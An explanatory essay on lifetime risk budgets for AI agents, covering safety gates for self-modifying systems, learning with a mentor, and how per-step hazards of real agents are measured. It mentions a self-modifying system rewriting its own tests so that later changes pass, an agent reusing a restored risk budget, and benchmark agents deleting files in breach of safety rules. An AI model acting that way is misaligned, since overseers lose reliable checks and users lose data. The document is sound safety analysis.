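Each training episode in these experiments begins with a full risk budget. In the Pac-Man test, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues ran at least 500 episodes with a limit of 1% each. If every episode used its whole budget, the chance of at least one failure during training would be more than 99%. Such failures do no harm in a simulator, and resetting the budget is correct there, because each episode also begins with a new maze and a living player.

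Restarting an agent doesn't restore records deleted from a server. If the agent restarts every week with a new 1% risk budget and uses all of it, the cumulative chance of loss reaches 50% after 69 weeks. Giving each new version a new budget has the same effect, so each version should start with only what remains of the previous version's budget.

If the operators store the balance in the database that the agent looks after, restoring yesterday's backup also restores yesterday's balance, and the agent can use the same part of the risk budget twice. Storing the balance in a separate record that the agent can't edit avoids this.

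Replanning is harmless as long as the new plan starts from the remaining budget. The agent that survived a 0.4% risk should plan with 0.602%, not the original 1%. A subtler mistake is to change the split after learning the outcome. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether an agent with a 1% budget does job A or job B, and the agent allocates 2% to A and 0 to B before the toss. If the result is B, a planner might reason that the overall budget was 1% and grant the agent that much. The average allowance is then 1.5%, because the agent would have kept its 2% if the result had been A.

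In a related result, Heck and colleagues prove that updating a shield built from logs is safe between runs but may not be safe during a run, even if every version of the shield is safe by itself. In the coin-toss example, a run that goes to job A could add permission for the destructive method there, and a run that goes to job B could do the same for job B. Each addition looks acceptable within its own run, but together they make loss certain. If the shield changes only between runs, the first addition is already in place when the second is considered, and the shield rejects the second.

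### When the budget runs out

The budget is exhausted once the balance falls to the unavoidable risk of the current state. From then on, the shield allows only the safest actions. In *normal*, the server agent can keep serving requests but can't install another upgrade. In *damaged*, the safest action is to wait, so normal operation ends for good even though a 99.9% chance of rescue is still available.

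A designer can prevent this by raising the minimum balance of each state from its unavoidable risk to one minus its recovery value. For *damaged*, the minimum is then 0.1%, the risk of the best rescue. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' guarantee still holds, because the Bellman equation ensures that some action in every state keeps the average minimum of the next states within the current state's minimum. An agent must reserve this amount before upgrading. It then always has enough budget to attempt a rescue, though the shield still doesn't force it to.

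The budget can also run out at a bad time. A running balance lets an agent save its budget for a risky database move at step 1,000, but the agent needs a reason to save. Learning algorithms usually give later rewards less weight. If each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 1%, a reward at step 1,000 counts for about 1/23,000 as much as the same reward now. An agent trained this way will tend to spend its budget on early, minor gains and have nothing left for the database move. Operators could reserve part of the budget for tasks they know are coming.

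They could also grant more budget whenever it runs out, but granting another 1% every time has the same effect as resetting the balance every week.

A finite risk budget doesn't have to run out. If an agent starts with 1% and never uses more than half of what remains on a single action, it will always have some left. But it can't keep choosing "work" for long under this rule, because the risk of that action stays at 0.1% each time while the budget shrinks. The agent can keep taking risks indefinitely only if it finds safer and safer ways to do its job.

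## Can an AI keep learning or modifying itself on a finite risk budget?

Learning can make an agent's work safer, but it also carries risks. On the server with one backup, a new restore procedure may protect the data better than the old one, or it may contain a bug that destroys the backup. An agent that keeps adopting changes forever can stay within a finite risk budget only if the risks of those changes add up to a finite total. Whether it can still adopt useful changes under that limit depends largely on how much evidence it can gather about each one.

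### Rejecting unsafe changes without rejecting everything

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies a system that keeps proposing changes to itself and a gate that accepts or rejects each of them. Let uₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the nth change if that change is unsafe, and let gₙ be the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens sets two conditions:

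- The uₙ have a finite sum, so there is a positive chance that the gate never accepts an unsafe change.
- The gₙ have an infinite sum, so the system doesn't stop improving.

A gate can meet the first condition by rejecting every change, or the second by accepting every change. Meeting both is hard because the gate's only input is a summary of each change, such as a test score, and a safe change can have the same score as an unsafe one.

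Suppose the scores of safe changes always follow one distribution and the scores of unsafe changes always follow another. For each score x, let R(x) be the number of times more likely that score is for a safe change than for an unsafe one. The proof that the conditions conflict takes four steps:

1. The gate accepts some set of scores. Let A(x) be 1 for scores in that set and 0 for all others. Then u is the average of A(x) over unsafe changes, and g is the average of R(x) × A(x), also over unsafe changes.
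2. Hölder's inequality limits the average of a product. For any number a above 1, it gives g ≤ C × u^(1 − 1/a), where C is the average of R(x)^a over unsafe changes, raised to the power 1/a.
3. Suppose the uₙ shrink at least as fast as a power of n, so that uₙ ≤ c/n^p for some p above 1. Then gₙ is at most a constant times 1/n^(p(1 − 1/a)).
4. If C is finite for a large enough a, the exponent p(1 − 1/a) is above 1. The gₙ then have a finite sum, so the second condition fails.

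For example, suppose both sets of scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and their averages are 1 apart (a separation of 1, in Scrivens's terms). With a = 3, C is about 2.72, so g is at most 2.72 × u^(2/3). If uₙ = 6ε/(π²n²), with a total of ε = 0.01, the gate accepts an average of at most 0.33 safe changes over unlimited time, even if every proposal is safe.

The theorem doesn't cover schedules like 1/(n ln² n), which shrink more slowly than any such power. Scrivens acknowledges that a gate might meet both conditions on such a schedule. With normally distributed scores the best gate does meet them, because the ratio of g to u grows fast enough as u shrinks to make the sum of the gₙ infinite. But the gate then accepts safe changes very rarely.

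### A million proposals

For a limited number of proposals, Scrivens calculates the exact maximum number of safe changes that a gate can let through within the risk budget. The best gate accepts every proposal that scores above some threshold, and dividing the budget equally among the proposals lets through the most safe changes.

If a risk budget of 1 is spread evenly over a million proposals, each unsafe change may pass with probability one in a million. At separation 1, this puts the threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe score and 3.75 above the average safe score. A safe change then passes with probability 0.0000872, so the gate accepts about 87 of a million safe proposals. Scrivens compares this with a gate that never accepts an unsafe change and accepts half of all safe ones, or about 500,000.

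However, a budget of 1 hardly limits the risk at all. It is a limit on the expected number of unsafe acceptances if every proposal is unsafe, and the union bound turns it into a probability of at most 100%. A budget that does limit the probability allows far fewer good changes:

| Budget for a million proposals | Chance of at least one unsafe acceptance, if all proposals are unsafe | Expected acceptances, if all proposals are safe |
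|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 87 |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 13 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 2 |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.3 |

(The middle column assumes that the gate's errors are independent.)

Real proposals include both safe and unsafe changes. In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), Scrivens made random changes to a small neural network that steers a simulated robot around obstacles, and about 19% of them were safe. At that rate, with a budget of 1 and a separation of 1, the gate would accept about 17 safe changes in a million proposals and have a 56% chance of accepting at least one unsafe change.

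Scrivens measured much lower separations on three other simulated robots, between 0.059 and 0.091. All 18 classifiers tried as gates on the first robot failed the two conditions. One accepted 42% of safe changes but also 37% of unsafe ones. Another, retrained every 50 steps, rejected everything after step 42. These results show that the classifiers were poor, but they are a weaker test of the theorem, because a gate with a constant error rate fails the first condition however good its scores are, and most of these gates were never made stricter over time.

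### Zero risk by proof

Scrivens avoids this problem with a gate that accepts a change only if it can prove the change is safe. In the example, the gate accepts changes that stay within a ball around parameters already known to be safe. Suppose the robot's path under those parameters stays at least 0.326 from every obstacle, and changing the parameters by a distance d moves the path by at most 44.57 × d. Any change smaller than 0.326/44.57, or about 0.0073, then keeps the robot clear of the obstacles, so the gate only has to measure the size of the change.

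The theorem does not apply to this gate, even though the gate is also a yes-or-no rule. The theorem assumes that safe and unsafe changes can be indistinguishable to the gate, but there are no unsafe changes inside the ball. This exception depends on knowledge of the system, so it also covers any other rule based on the same knowledge.

The risk is zero only if the starting parameters are safe in all the scenarios that matter, the limit on how much the behaviour can change is correct, and the definition of safety covers the harms that people care about. Scrivens checks the starting parameters against only a fixed list of scenarios.

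The second of these is hard to prove. For a robot controller with 17,408 parameters, Scrivens estimated the sensitivity at 8.5 from random trials, but could prove only that it was at most 6,533. The provably safe ball was therefore about 770 times smaller than the estimated one. For language models, Scrivens relies on estimates with a safety factor of 5. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, all 50 changes sampled inside the ball were safe. At 95% confidence, that sample alone does not rule out nearly 6% of such changes being unsafe.

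The third is choosing the right test. In the GPT-2 experiment, "safe" meant only that the model's error measure on ordinary text did not double. On Qwen2.5-7B, a larger language model, a stricter check with 50 prompts found 20 violations that a simpler check had missed.

A single ball also limits how much the system can learn. The gate could accept infinitely many changes inside the ball, which satisfies the second condition, but the system could never move past its edge. In one test, the robot controller improved by about 3% and used up 95% of the ball's radius. To continue, the system has to verify its new parameters and draw a new ball around them. Scrivens did this 42 times in 200 training steps on Qwen2.5-7B. If each new ball had an independent 0.1% chance of being based on a wrong estimate, the chance of at least one such error would be 4% after 42 balls and would approach 100% with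 unlimited repetition. Even a gate based on verification therefore needs its probabilities of error to have a finite sum over unlimited time.

### Collecting more evidence each time

Some gates can instead collect more evidence. Suppose the gate could obtain 23 independent scores for each change, each with a separation of 1. The average of the 23 scores has a separation of √23, or about 4.8, just above the threshold of 4.75. With the same budget of 1 for a million proposals, the gate would then accept slightly more than half of all safe changes, instead of 87 in a million. With a budget of 0.01, it would need 32 scores per change to do the same.

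Wu and colleagues take this approach with a self-modifying system that compares each proposed version of itself with the current one on fresh tasks. Let αₖ be the limit on the chance that the kth test accepts a change that is not an improvement. As before, if the αₖ add up to at most δ, the chance of ever accepting such a change is at most δ. If the system also uses the same measure of performance throughout and makes only changes that pass a test, then with probability at least 1 − δ its performance on that measure never falls.

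One suitable schedule is αₖ = δ/[k(k + 1)]. The thousandth test then has to be about 500,000 times as strict as the first, but it doesn't need anything like 500,000 times as much data. Suppose each comparison between the versions gives a number between −1 and 1, and the new version is better by μ on average. To accept it with probability 90%, it is enough to have more than

(2/μ²) × (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln 10)²

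comparisons. This grows only with the logarithm of 1/αₖ, because the chance that an average is wrong by a fixed amount falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. With δ = 0.05 and μ = 0.1, the formula gives:

| Test number | Permitted error αₖ | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 2,360 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 3,680 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 5,030 |
| 1,000 | 0.00000005 | 6,310 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 9,940 |

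A system that can run these tests can keep accepting improvements forever on a 5% risk budget. The number of comparisons each test needs depends much more on the size of the improvement than on how many tests came before. An improvement of 0.01 needs 100 times as many comparisons as one of 0.1, so the first test would take about 236,000. A mature system whose remaining improvements are all small may therefore have to stop because testing them takes too many comparisons, even though the risk budget would let it continue.

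Wu and colleagues also show that if the amount of evidence can't grow, the expected number of accepted changes is finite. Suppose that no test result is more than C times as likely for a real improvement as for a change with no effect. The test accepts a change with no effect with probability at most αₖ, so it accepts a real improvement with probability at most C × αₖ. Since the αₖ sum to at most δ, the expected number of acceptances over all tests is at most Cδ.

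This holds for every schedule with a finite sum, including the slow ones that Scrivens's theorem does not cover. But the limit can be enormous. For tests with up to 512 yes-or-no observations, C is 2⁵¹², which guarantees that improvement stops but is too large to help predict when.

Power falls much sooner. With at most 512 observations and an improvement of 0.1, even the best possible test accepts the improvement 62% of the time on the first attempt, 15% on the tenth and 4% on the fortieth.

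Scrivens's impossibility theorem and the result of Wu and colleagues are compatible because the theorem assumes a gate that gets the same kind of limited evidence about every proposal, while Wu and colleagues allow each test to be larger than the last. Which result applies depends on whether the system can get new evidence. Rerunning a classifier on the same parameters adds no evidence because it produces the same score. A hundred simulated restores may produce a hundred independent results, but they give no evidence about a fault that the simulator leaves out.

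### How well the tests worked

Wu and colleagues tried their method on a program that calculates areas under curves by dividing them into intervals. The program could change the number of intervals, and its score was the share of 36 problems that it solved accurately enough. They simulated 2,000 runs, each with 40 rounds of proposals, and compared several rules for accepting changes:

| Rule | Runs with a change that was no improvement | Final score | Comparisons per run |
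|---|---|---|---|
| Accept after a quick check on 8 tasks | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Confirm each change with a fixed 5% error limit | 0 | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Confirm with shrinking error limits | 0 | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 47.2% | 0 |

Confirmation clearly helped, but shrinking the error limits showed no benefit over a fixed limit, though forty rounds may be too few to reveal one. There were no errors with the fixed limit here, but it provides no guarantee over unlimited time. With a stricter standard of accuracy, even the quick check made no errors, so confirmation only added work.

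In a second set of simulations, with artificial changes of known quality, the fixed limit let a useless or harmful change through in 3.4% to 4% of runs, compared with 0.15% to 0.2% for the shrinking limits. Nearly all the difference came from changes with no effect. The shrinking limits also rejected more good changes. When the largest possible improvement was 0.1, they accepted about 0.3 good changes per run, compared with 1.3 for the fixed limit.

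Wu and colleagues also ran the method on an image classifier. It accepted a first change that raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points, then rejected a second that looked slightly better during development but not in the final test. Each final test compared the two versions on 25,000 images and took about half a minute, while the training took about four hours. In a case like this, evidence is quick to gather, and a wrong decision would have been easy to reverse.

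### Better on average is not the same as safe

The theorem limits the probability of accepting a change that doesn't improve the chosen measure, but as Wu and colleagues point out, it doesn't limit the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose a new version of the server agent completes 80% of its tasks instead of 70%, but has a one in 100,000 chance per task of destroying the data and the backup. The completion rate still improves by almost 10 percentage points, so the test should accept the new version. The chance of even one destroyed server in 2,360 test tasks is about 2%, and it would count as a single failed task.

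If the agent then completes 69,000 tasks, it has about an even chance of losing everything. The tests stayed within their risk budget, but that budget covers only wrong decisions about performance, so the hazard of the accepted agent needs a separate budget.

The guarantee also requires that the system can't change the tests, the test data or the record of how much budget it has used. Wu and colleagues put these in a protected layer. Without that protection, a system that can rewrite any part of itself could accept a change to the test and then pass every later test under the new rules. Changing this layer needs a separate argument for why the new rules are valid, and any risk in that argument must come out of the same lifetime budget.

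### Asking someone who knows

An agent can sometimes learn about a dangerous action by asking a person instead of trying it. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that receives an input at each step and either chooses an action itself or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff of a step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The agent aims to maximise the *product* of the payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout.

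Most theories of learning use the sum of the payoffs instead, so an agent can make any number of mistakes as long as they become rare. When payoffs are multiplied, a single payoff of 0 makes the product 0.

The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's chance on the same inputs. Plaut and colleagues want regret to approach 0 as the planned number of steps, T, grows, while the agent asks the mentor about a shrinking share of those steps.

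They first prove that this is impossible in general. If the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question approaches 0, there are always environments in which the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe. This is true even if similar inputs carry similar risks.

For example, suppose the possible inputs fall into a million sections, and in each section one of two actions is correct. A wrong action carries a risk of at most one in two million, and on average one in four million. Suppose also that the agent asks 10,000 questions in 100 million steps. It never asks about at least 99% of the sections, and the mentor's action in one section gives no information about the others, so the agent chooses wrongly about half the time. The total hazard over all the steps is about 12, which leaves the agent about a four in a million chance of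 avoiding catastrophe.

The agent needs some pattern that connects the sections. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies simple enough for an ordinary learning algorithm to learn when mistakes are harmless. They also assume what they call local generalization, which means that copying the mentor's action from a similar input adds a risk of at most a constant times the distance between the two inputs.

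The algorithm uses an ordinary learning method to predict what the mentor would do, and checks its predictions with occasional random questions. It also asks for help unless it has already seen the mentor take the predicted action on a similar enough input. The learning method limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity test limits how much risk each mistake can add. For longer runs, the agent uses a stricter similarity test, so the risk from each mistake falls faster than the number of mistakes grows.

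If a single number describes each input, the results are roughly as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Planned steps T | Mistakes | Added risk per mistake | Total added risk | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 100 | 10% | 32% |
| 1 million | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.1% | 3% |

The longer the *planned* run, the lower the total added risk, because the agent is more careful from the start. During a run, the accumulated risk can only grow.

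If nobody knows how long the agent will operate, it can work in phases, each twice as long as the last and with a stricter similarity test. If the first phase lasts a million steps, the phases add risks of about 1%, 0.8%, 0.6% and so on, which total about 5% over unlimited time. The share of steps on which the agent asks a question still falls towards 0. Under these assumptions, an agent can therefore keep learning on a finite risk budget, as long as it keeps asking occasional questions.

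### When actions change the future

In that model, the agent and mentor are compared on the same sequence of inputs, so the comparison doesn't count the agent's failure to reach better situations that the mentor would have reached. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to MDPs in which some actions are irreversible and the agent also has to earn rewards. It compares the agent's rewards with those of a mentor who starts from the same state and chooses their own actions.

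The paper shows that an algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in the first model also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor in the second. Very roughly, this is because a step that takes the agent somewhere the mentor would not have gone can reduce its reward by at most one unit for each of the T steps. If the total added chance of such steps is small, the average loss per step is small too. The paper proves that both the average loss and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question approach 0 as T grows.

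The share of steps on which the agent asks a question can fall toward 0 extremely slowly. If ten numbers describe each state instead of one, the formula puts that share at about 39% over a run of a billion steps, leaving out constants. The agent must also be able to measure exactly how similar two states are. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

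### A mentor who makes mistakes

Low regret means the agent is almost as safe as its mentor, which is of little use if the mentor isn't safe. Suppose the mentor has a constant hazard of 0.001 per step. Over 10,000 steps, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.000045. An agent that destroys the server at the first step then has a regret of only 0.000045, because regret can't exceed the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe.

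Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that low regret is trivial in this case, and they recommend not using the agent at all where no mentor is almost always safe. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues use the difference between the logarithms of the two chances instead. This version does detect a more dangerous agent:

| Steps | Mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe | Regret of an agent lost at step 1 | Logarithmic regret of an agent with a hazard of 0.002 |
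|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.37 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.0045% | 0.000045 | 10 |

A logarithmic regret of 10 means that the mentor is about 22,000 times as likely as the agent to have avoided catastrophe. But an agent that copies this mentor perfectly has a regret of 0 by either measure and is still certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. Lifetime risk is limited only if the mentor's own hazards have a finite sum. A human administrator who makes a fatal mistake once in a million decisions doesn't meet that condition, although they may be a very good mentor for ten thousand decisions.

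### An agent that assumes the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) takes a Bayesian approach that doesn't need a measure of similarity. The agent starts with a possibly infinite list of world models, gives each a weight, and updates the weights as it observes the world. At each step, it takes the highest-weighted models until their combined weight exceeds a fixed level β, such as 0.95, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case value across those models. It asks a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every plan has a worst-case value of 0.

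They prove that such an agent is unlikely to do something that has never happened before. Let E be an event that an action can cause, such as deleting the only backup, and let w be the starting weight of the true model. The proof uses a second model, with starting weight c × w, that agrees with the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

1. Until E happens, both models make the same predictions, so no observation can change the ratio of their weights. The second model always has c times the weight of the true one.
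2. As long as the second model's weight is above 1 − β, the agent has to include it among the models it considers. Any plan that immediately causes E then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor.
3. The true model's weight could fall because of misleading observations. But one divided by that weight is a supermartingale, so by Doob's inequality it rarely rises far. The chance that the second model's weight *ever* falls to 1 − β is at most (1 − β)/(c × w).

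Therefore, with probability at least 1 − (1 − β)/(c × w), the agent never causes E for the first time unless the mentor chooses the action. This guarantee covers unlimited time without dividing a risk budget among the steps, because the proof bounds the probability that a weight ever falls too low. Nobody has to describe E to the agent, as long as the agent's list of models includes the one that predicts disaster after E.

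The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the probability of failure to 1% requires β to be 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true model gains weight. If w rises to 0.5, a β of 0.999995 is enough.

Pessimism doesn't stop the agent from learning. Cohen and Hutter prove that its expected rewards eventually become at least as good as the mentor's and that the probability of asking the mentor approaches 0. The agent can even do better than the mentor. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between rewards of 1 and 1/2, the agent learns to choose the larger one more than half the time. However, their theorem doesn't specify how long any of this takes. The true model must also be on the agent's list, and the calculations are intractable with a list long enough to make that plausible.

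Whether the theorem rules out repeated small risks depends on how one defines E. In the wait-or-work system, suppose E is the loss itself. "Work" leads to loss only by chance, after the agent has chosen it, and that chance may be small enough for the agent to accept even in the worst of its models. The theorem would then not rule out that the agent could work repeatedly until the system was lost.

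But E may depend on the whole history, so E can also be "the eleventh use of work". With a high enough β, the agent is then unlikely to go beyond ten uses on its own, which limits the risk from its uses of work to about 1%. The mentor can still choose an eleventh use, and after that this limit no longer restricts the agent.

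## How well can the risk per step of real AI agents be measured?

The probabilities in the server example are illustrative, but the operators of a real agent have to estimate theirs. If a 1% lifetime risk budget is spread over unlimited time by the schedule ε/[t(t + 1)], the risk allowed at step 1,000 is only one in 100 million. Tests of current agents can show that a risk is too high for such a budget, but hardly ever that it is low enough.

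### Safety rules that agents forget

Shen and colleagues built a benchmark, SCARBench, to measure how often agents overlook a safety rule after a long conversation. It has 103 scenarios involving files, email, finance, calendars and devices, network requests and scripts. In each one, a user sets a task with a safety rule, such as backing up a file before deleting it, and later asks the agent to resume the task.

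Each scenario has four versions, for a total of 412 instances. The conversation before the task resumes is either short or long, and the user either restates the rule or leaves it in the earlier history. The long conversations contain about 6,000 tokens (word fragments) of harmless, unrelated chat.

Each agent attempted every instance five times, which gives 515 matched pairs of long conversations. A pair counts as a strict failure only if the agent completes the task safely when the user restates the rule and unsafely when the user doesn't. The results were:

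| Model | Strict failures, no defence | Strict failures, two-layer defence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11.5% | 0 |
| Qwen-3.6 | 9.1% | 1.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 8.9% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.7% | 0.2% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 6.8% | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.5% | 3.3% |

In the first layer of the defence, a language model records each safety rule when the user states it, and adds any matching rules to the request when the task resumes. The second layer is an ordinary program that checks each proposed action against those rules before the action runs, and can block a deletion or make the missing backup first. The defence also helped agents finish their work. In long conversations where the user didn't restate the rule, GPT-5.5 completed 94.0% of tasks safely with the defence and 76.3% without it.

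### From a benchmark rate to a hazard

The steps that matter here are opportunities to break the rule, so the 11.5% is not GPT-5.5's hazard per step in normal use. Every SCARBench scenario contains one sensitive action that requires a precaution, whereas a deployed agent may exchange thousands of messages without meeting one.

The strict rate also depends on how the agent does in the matched run. Llama-3.1-8B has a lower strict rate than GPT-5.5, even though it completed 25% of the tasks unsafely when the rule was only in the long history, compared with 12.4% for GPT-5.5. Llama's strict rate is low because it safely completed only 13% of the tasks even when the user restated the rule, so few pairs could count as strict failures.

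The unsafe completion rate is closer to a hazard, but many violations do no lasting damage. If an agent deletes a file without a backup, a colleague may still have a copy. To estimate the risk of permanent loss per task from this kind of mistake, operators would have to multiply three numbers:

- the chance that a task contains such an opportunity;
- the chance that the agent then breaks the rule;
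- the chance that nobody can repair the damage.

With illustrative values of 1 in 1,000 for the first number and 1 in 100 for the third, and GPT-5.5's 12.4% as the second, the risk is about 1.2 in a million per task. If the first is instead 1 in 10 and the third 1 in 2, the risk is 0.62%, or 5,000 times as high. SCARBench measures only the second number, and only for its own mix of scenarios.

### What zero failures prove

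Suppose each trial fails independently with the same probability p. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, because any higher value would make it less than 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is about 3/n.

For 515 clean trials, the limit is 0.6%. But these trials are five repetitions of each of 103 scenarios. If an agent always did the same thing in the same scenario, the repetitions would add no information, and the limit would be 2.9%.

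The runs without the defence suggest that 2.9% is closer to the truth. Shen and colleagues give a 95% interval for GPT-5.5's strict failure rate that accounts for the repetitions and runs from 6.4% to 17.1%. About 137 independent pairs would give an interval of the same width. If the runs with the defence are also equivalent to about 137 independent pairs, the limit is about 2.2%. An agent with a hazard of 2.2% per opportunity has an even chance of breaking a rule within 32 opportunities.

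Much lower limits require far more trials:

| Hazard to rule out with 95% confidence | Clean independent trials | Time at one trial per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 6 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 570 years |
| 1 in 100 trillion | 300 trillion | 570 million years |

The last two rows show the schedule's requirements at step 1,000 and step 1,000,000. A thousand copies working in parallel could complete 300 million trials in about seven months. But the testers would also need 300 million independent situations typical of real use and a reliable way to judge every result. A single failure would raise the required number of trials to about 474 million.

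### The same problem in life-critical software

Engineers met this problem long before AI agents existed. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers software that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Software that just meets this limit runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails, so testers would wait an average of over a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

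They also ask whether extrapolating a trend in failure rates could replace a long test. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after programmers had removed one bug to less than 0.1% after they had removed six. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Developers who see failure rates fall with each new AI model have a similar problem, because they can't check whether the trend continues at rates too low to measure.

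Butler and Finelli allow for one exception, a system that rarely has to act but is quick to test. If the software receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the required testing takes only 16 days. Operators of an AI agent could test rare, well-defined jobs this way. If the server agent has to move its database once a year, they can rehearse the move thousands of times on copies, although this won't reveal faults that exist only on the real server.

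### What proof and prior evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that combining tests with other evidence raises the reliability that assessors can justify, but not enough for the most critical systems. In a later paper, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels that assessors can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

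One kind of prior evidence is confidence that a system has no faults at all, which Rushby and colleagues used for aircraft software. Suppose an inspection makes an assessor 90% sure that a safety check never fails. The value of 515 clean independent trials then depends on how bad the fault would be if there were one:

| Hazard if the check is faulty | Chance that it is faulty, after 515 clean trials |
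|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.2% |
| 1 in a million | 10.0% |

The trials nearly rule out a large fault but provide almost no evidence about a one-in-a-million fault. Only the inspection or a proof can justify confidence that there is no such fault.

A proof about one component may not cover the whole system. In SCARBench, the second layer of the defence applies rules mechanically, so an action runs only if it satisfies every active rule that applies to it. But a language model identifies which messages contain rules and which rules are relevant to the current task. If it misses a rule, the second layer can't enforce it. Some failures remained on four of the seven models.

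Layers can reduce the testing needed if they fail independently. If an agent proposes a dangerous action at one opportunity in 1,000 and a filter misses one such action in 1,000, the combined risk is one in a million per opportunity. Testers could then check each part with thousands of trials instead of millions. But Butler and Finelli warn that experiments can't establish independence at such low failure rates, because measuring how often both parts fail together is as hard as testing the whole system. The two layers in SCARBench aren't independent, since a rule that the language model fails to record is missing from both.

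### Do agents fail more or less often as they go on?

A hazard measured in short tests may not hold during long operation. When the user didn't restate the rule, GPT-5.5 completed 1.0% of tasks unsafely after a short conversation and 12.4% after a long one. The rate rose for all seven models. Restating the rule after the long conversation brought GPT-5.5's rate back to 1.0%.

METR's data on software tasks seemed to show a hazard that falls as a task goes on, but Ord noted in 2025 that a mixture of tasks with different constant hazards would produce the same pattern. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the same is true of a mixture of tasks with rising hazards. If the curve fitted across tasks has a Weibull shape of 0.6, the shape within each task could be 0.6 or any higher number. A shape above 1 means that the hazard rises.

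Repeating each task can help to distinguish these cases. Zhao gives an example of three hazard patterns that produce exactly the same curve of success against task length. For tasks that the agent completes half the time, they predict different chances that two attempts at the same task both succeed:

| Hazard within a task | Weibull shape | Both attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.8 | 33% |
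| Constant | 1 | 36% |
| Rising | 2 | 43% |

Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model in METR's repeated runs. When Zhao compared only runs from different batches, the results suggested a rising hazard for all five leading models in the older data release, and for three of the five that could be analysed in the newer one.

This reading assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a similar assumption on chains of simple arithmetic, where each step uses the previous result. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there. When the same steps were the first half of a 48-step chain, it got them right in 573 of 800. The drop was even larger for gpt-oss-20b. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

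The assumption failed in this test, so we can't tell from METR's data whether the hazard rises or falls during a task. The arithmetic runs don't depend on the assumption, and they showed errors building up faster in the second half of some chains. When Zhao gave the second half to Qwen3-8B as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, the error rate fell back to about that of a short chain. Restarting an agent may therefore lower its hazard, but someone has to make sure it restarts from a correct state.

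The data are also weakest for the high success rates that matter most for safety. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the length for 50%, and that the dataset is too small to measure the length for 95% success with confidence. For 99% success, Ord notes that two curves that fit the data about equally well give lengths that differ by a factor of 20.

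### Failed tasks and permanent losses

METR's curves show how often agents fail tasks, which is a poor guide to how often they cause permanent losses. If an agent writes a program that doesn't work, someone can usually try again. But an agent can also complete its task and still cause a permanent loss, for example by deleting a file without making the required backup.

*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) separates task failure from damage in a benchmark of 20 customer service and IT tasks. An incorrect result that the agent was authorised to produce counts as a task failure. A change counts as damage only if it is irreversible and outside the agent's authority. Irreversible changes include deletions and sent messages, which the agent's tools can't undo, and changes made without a required approval, because resetting them doesn't supply the missing approval.

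The paper argues that auditing an agent once can't reliably reveal this kind of damage. If a task leads to damage in 10% of runs, for example, one run has a 90% chance of missing it. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### How often agents take irreversible actions

The largest published measurement comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed 998,481 tool calls made through the company's programming interface. About 0.8% of the calls, or roughly 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. About 73% appeared to involve a human in some way, though this is probably an overestimate. Human involvement was less common in the most complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest (87%).

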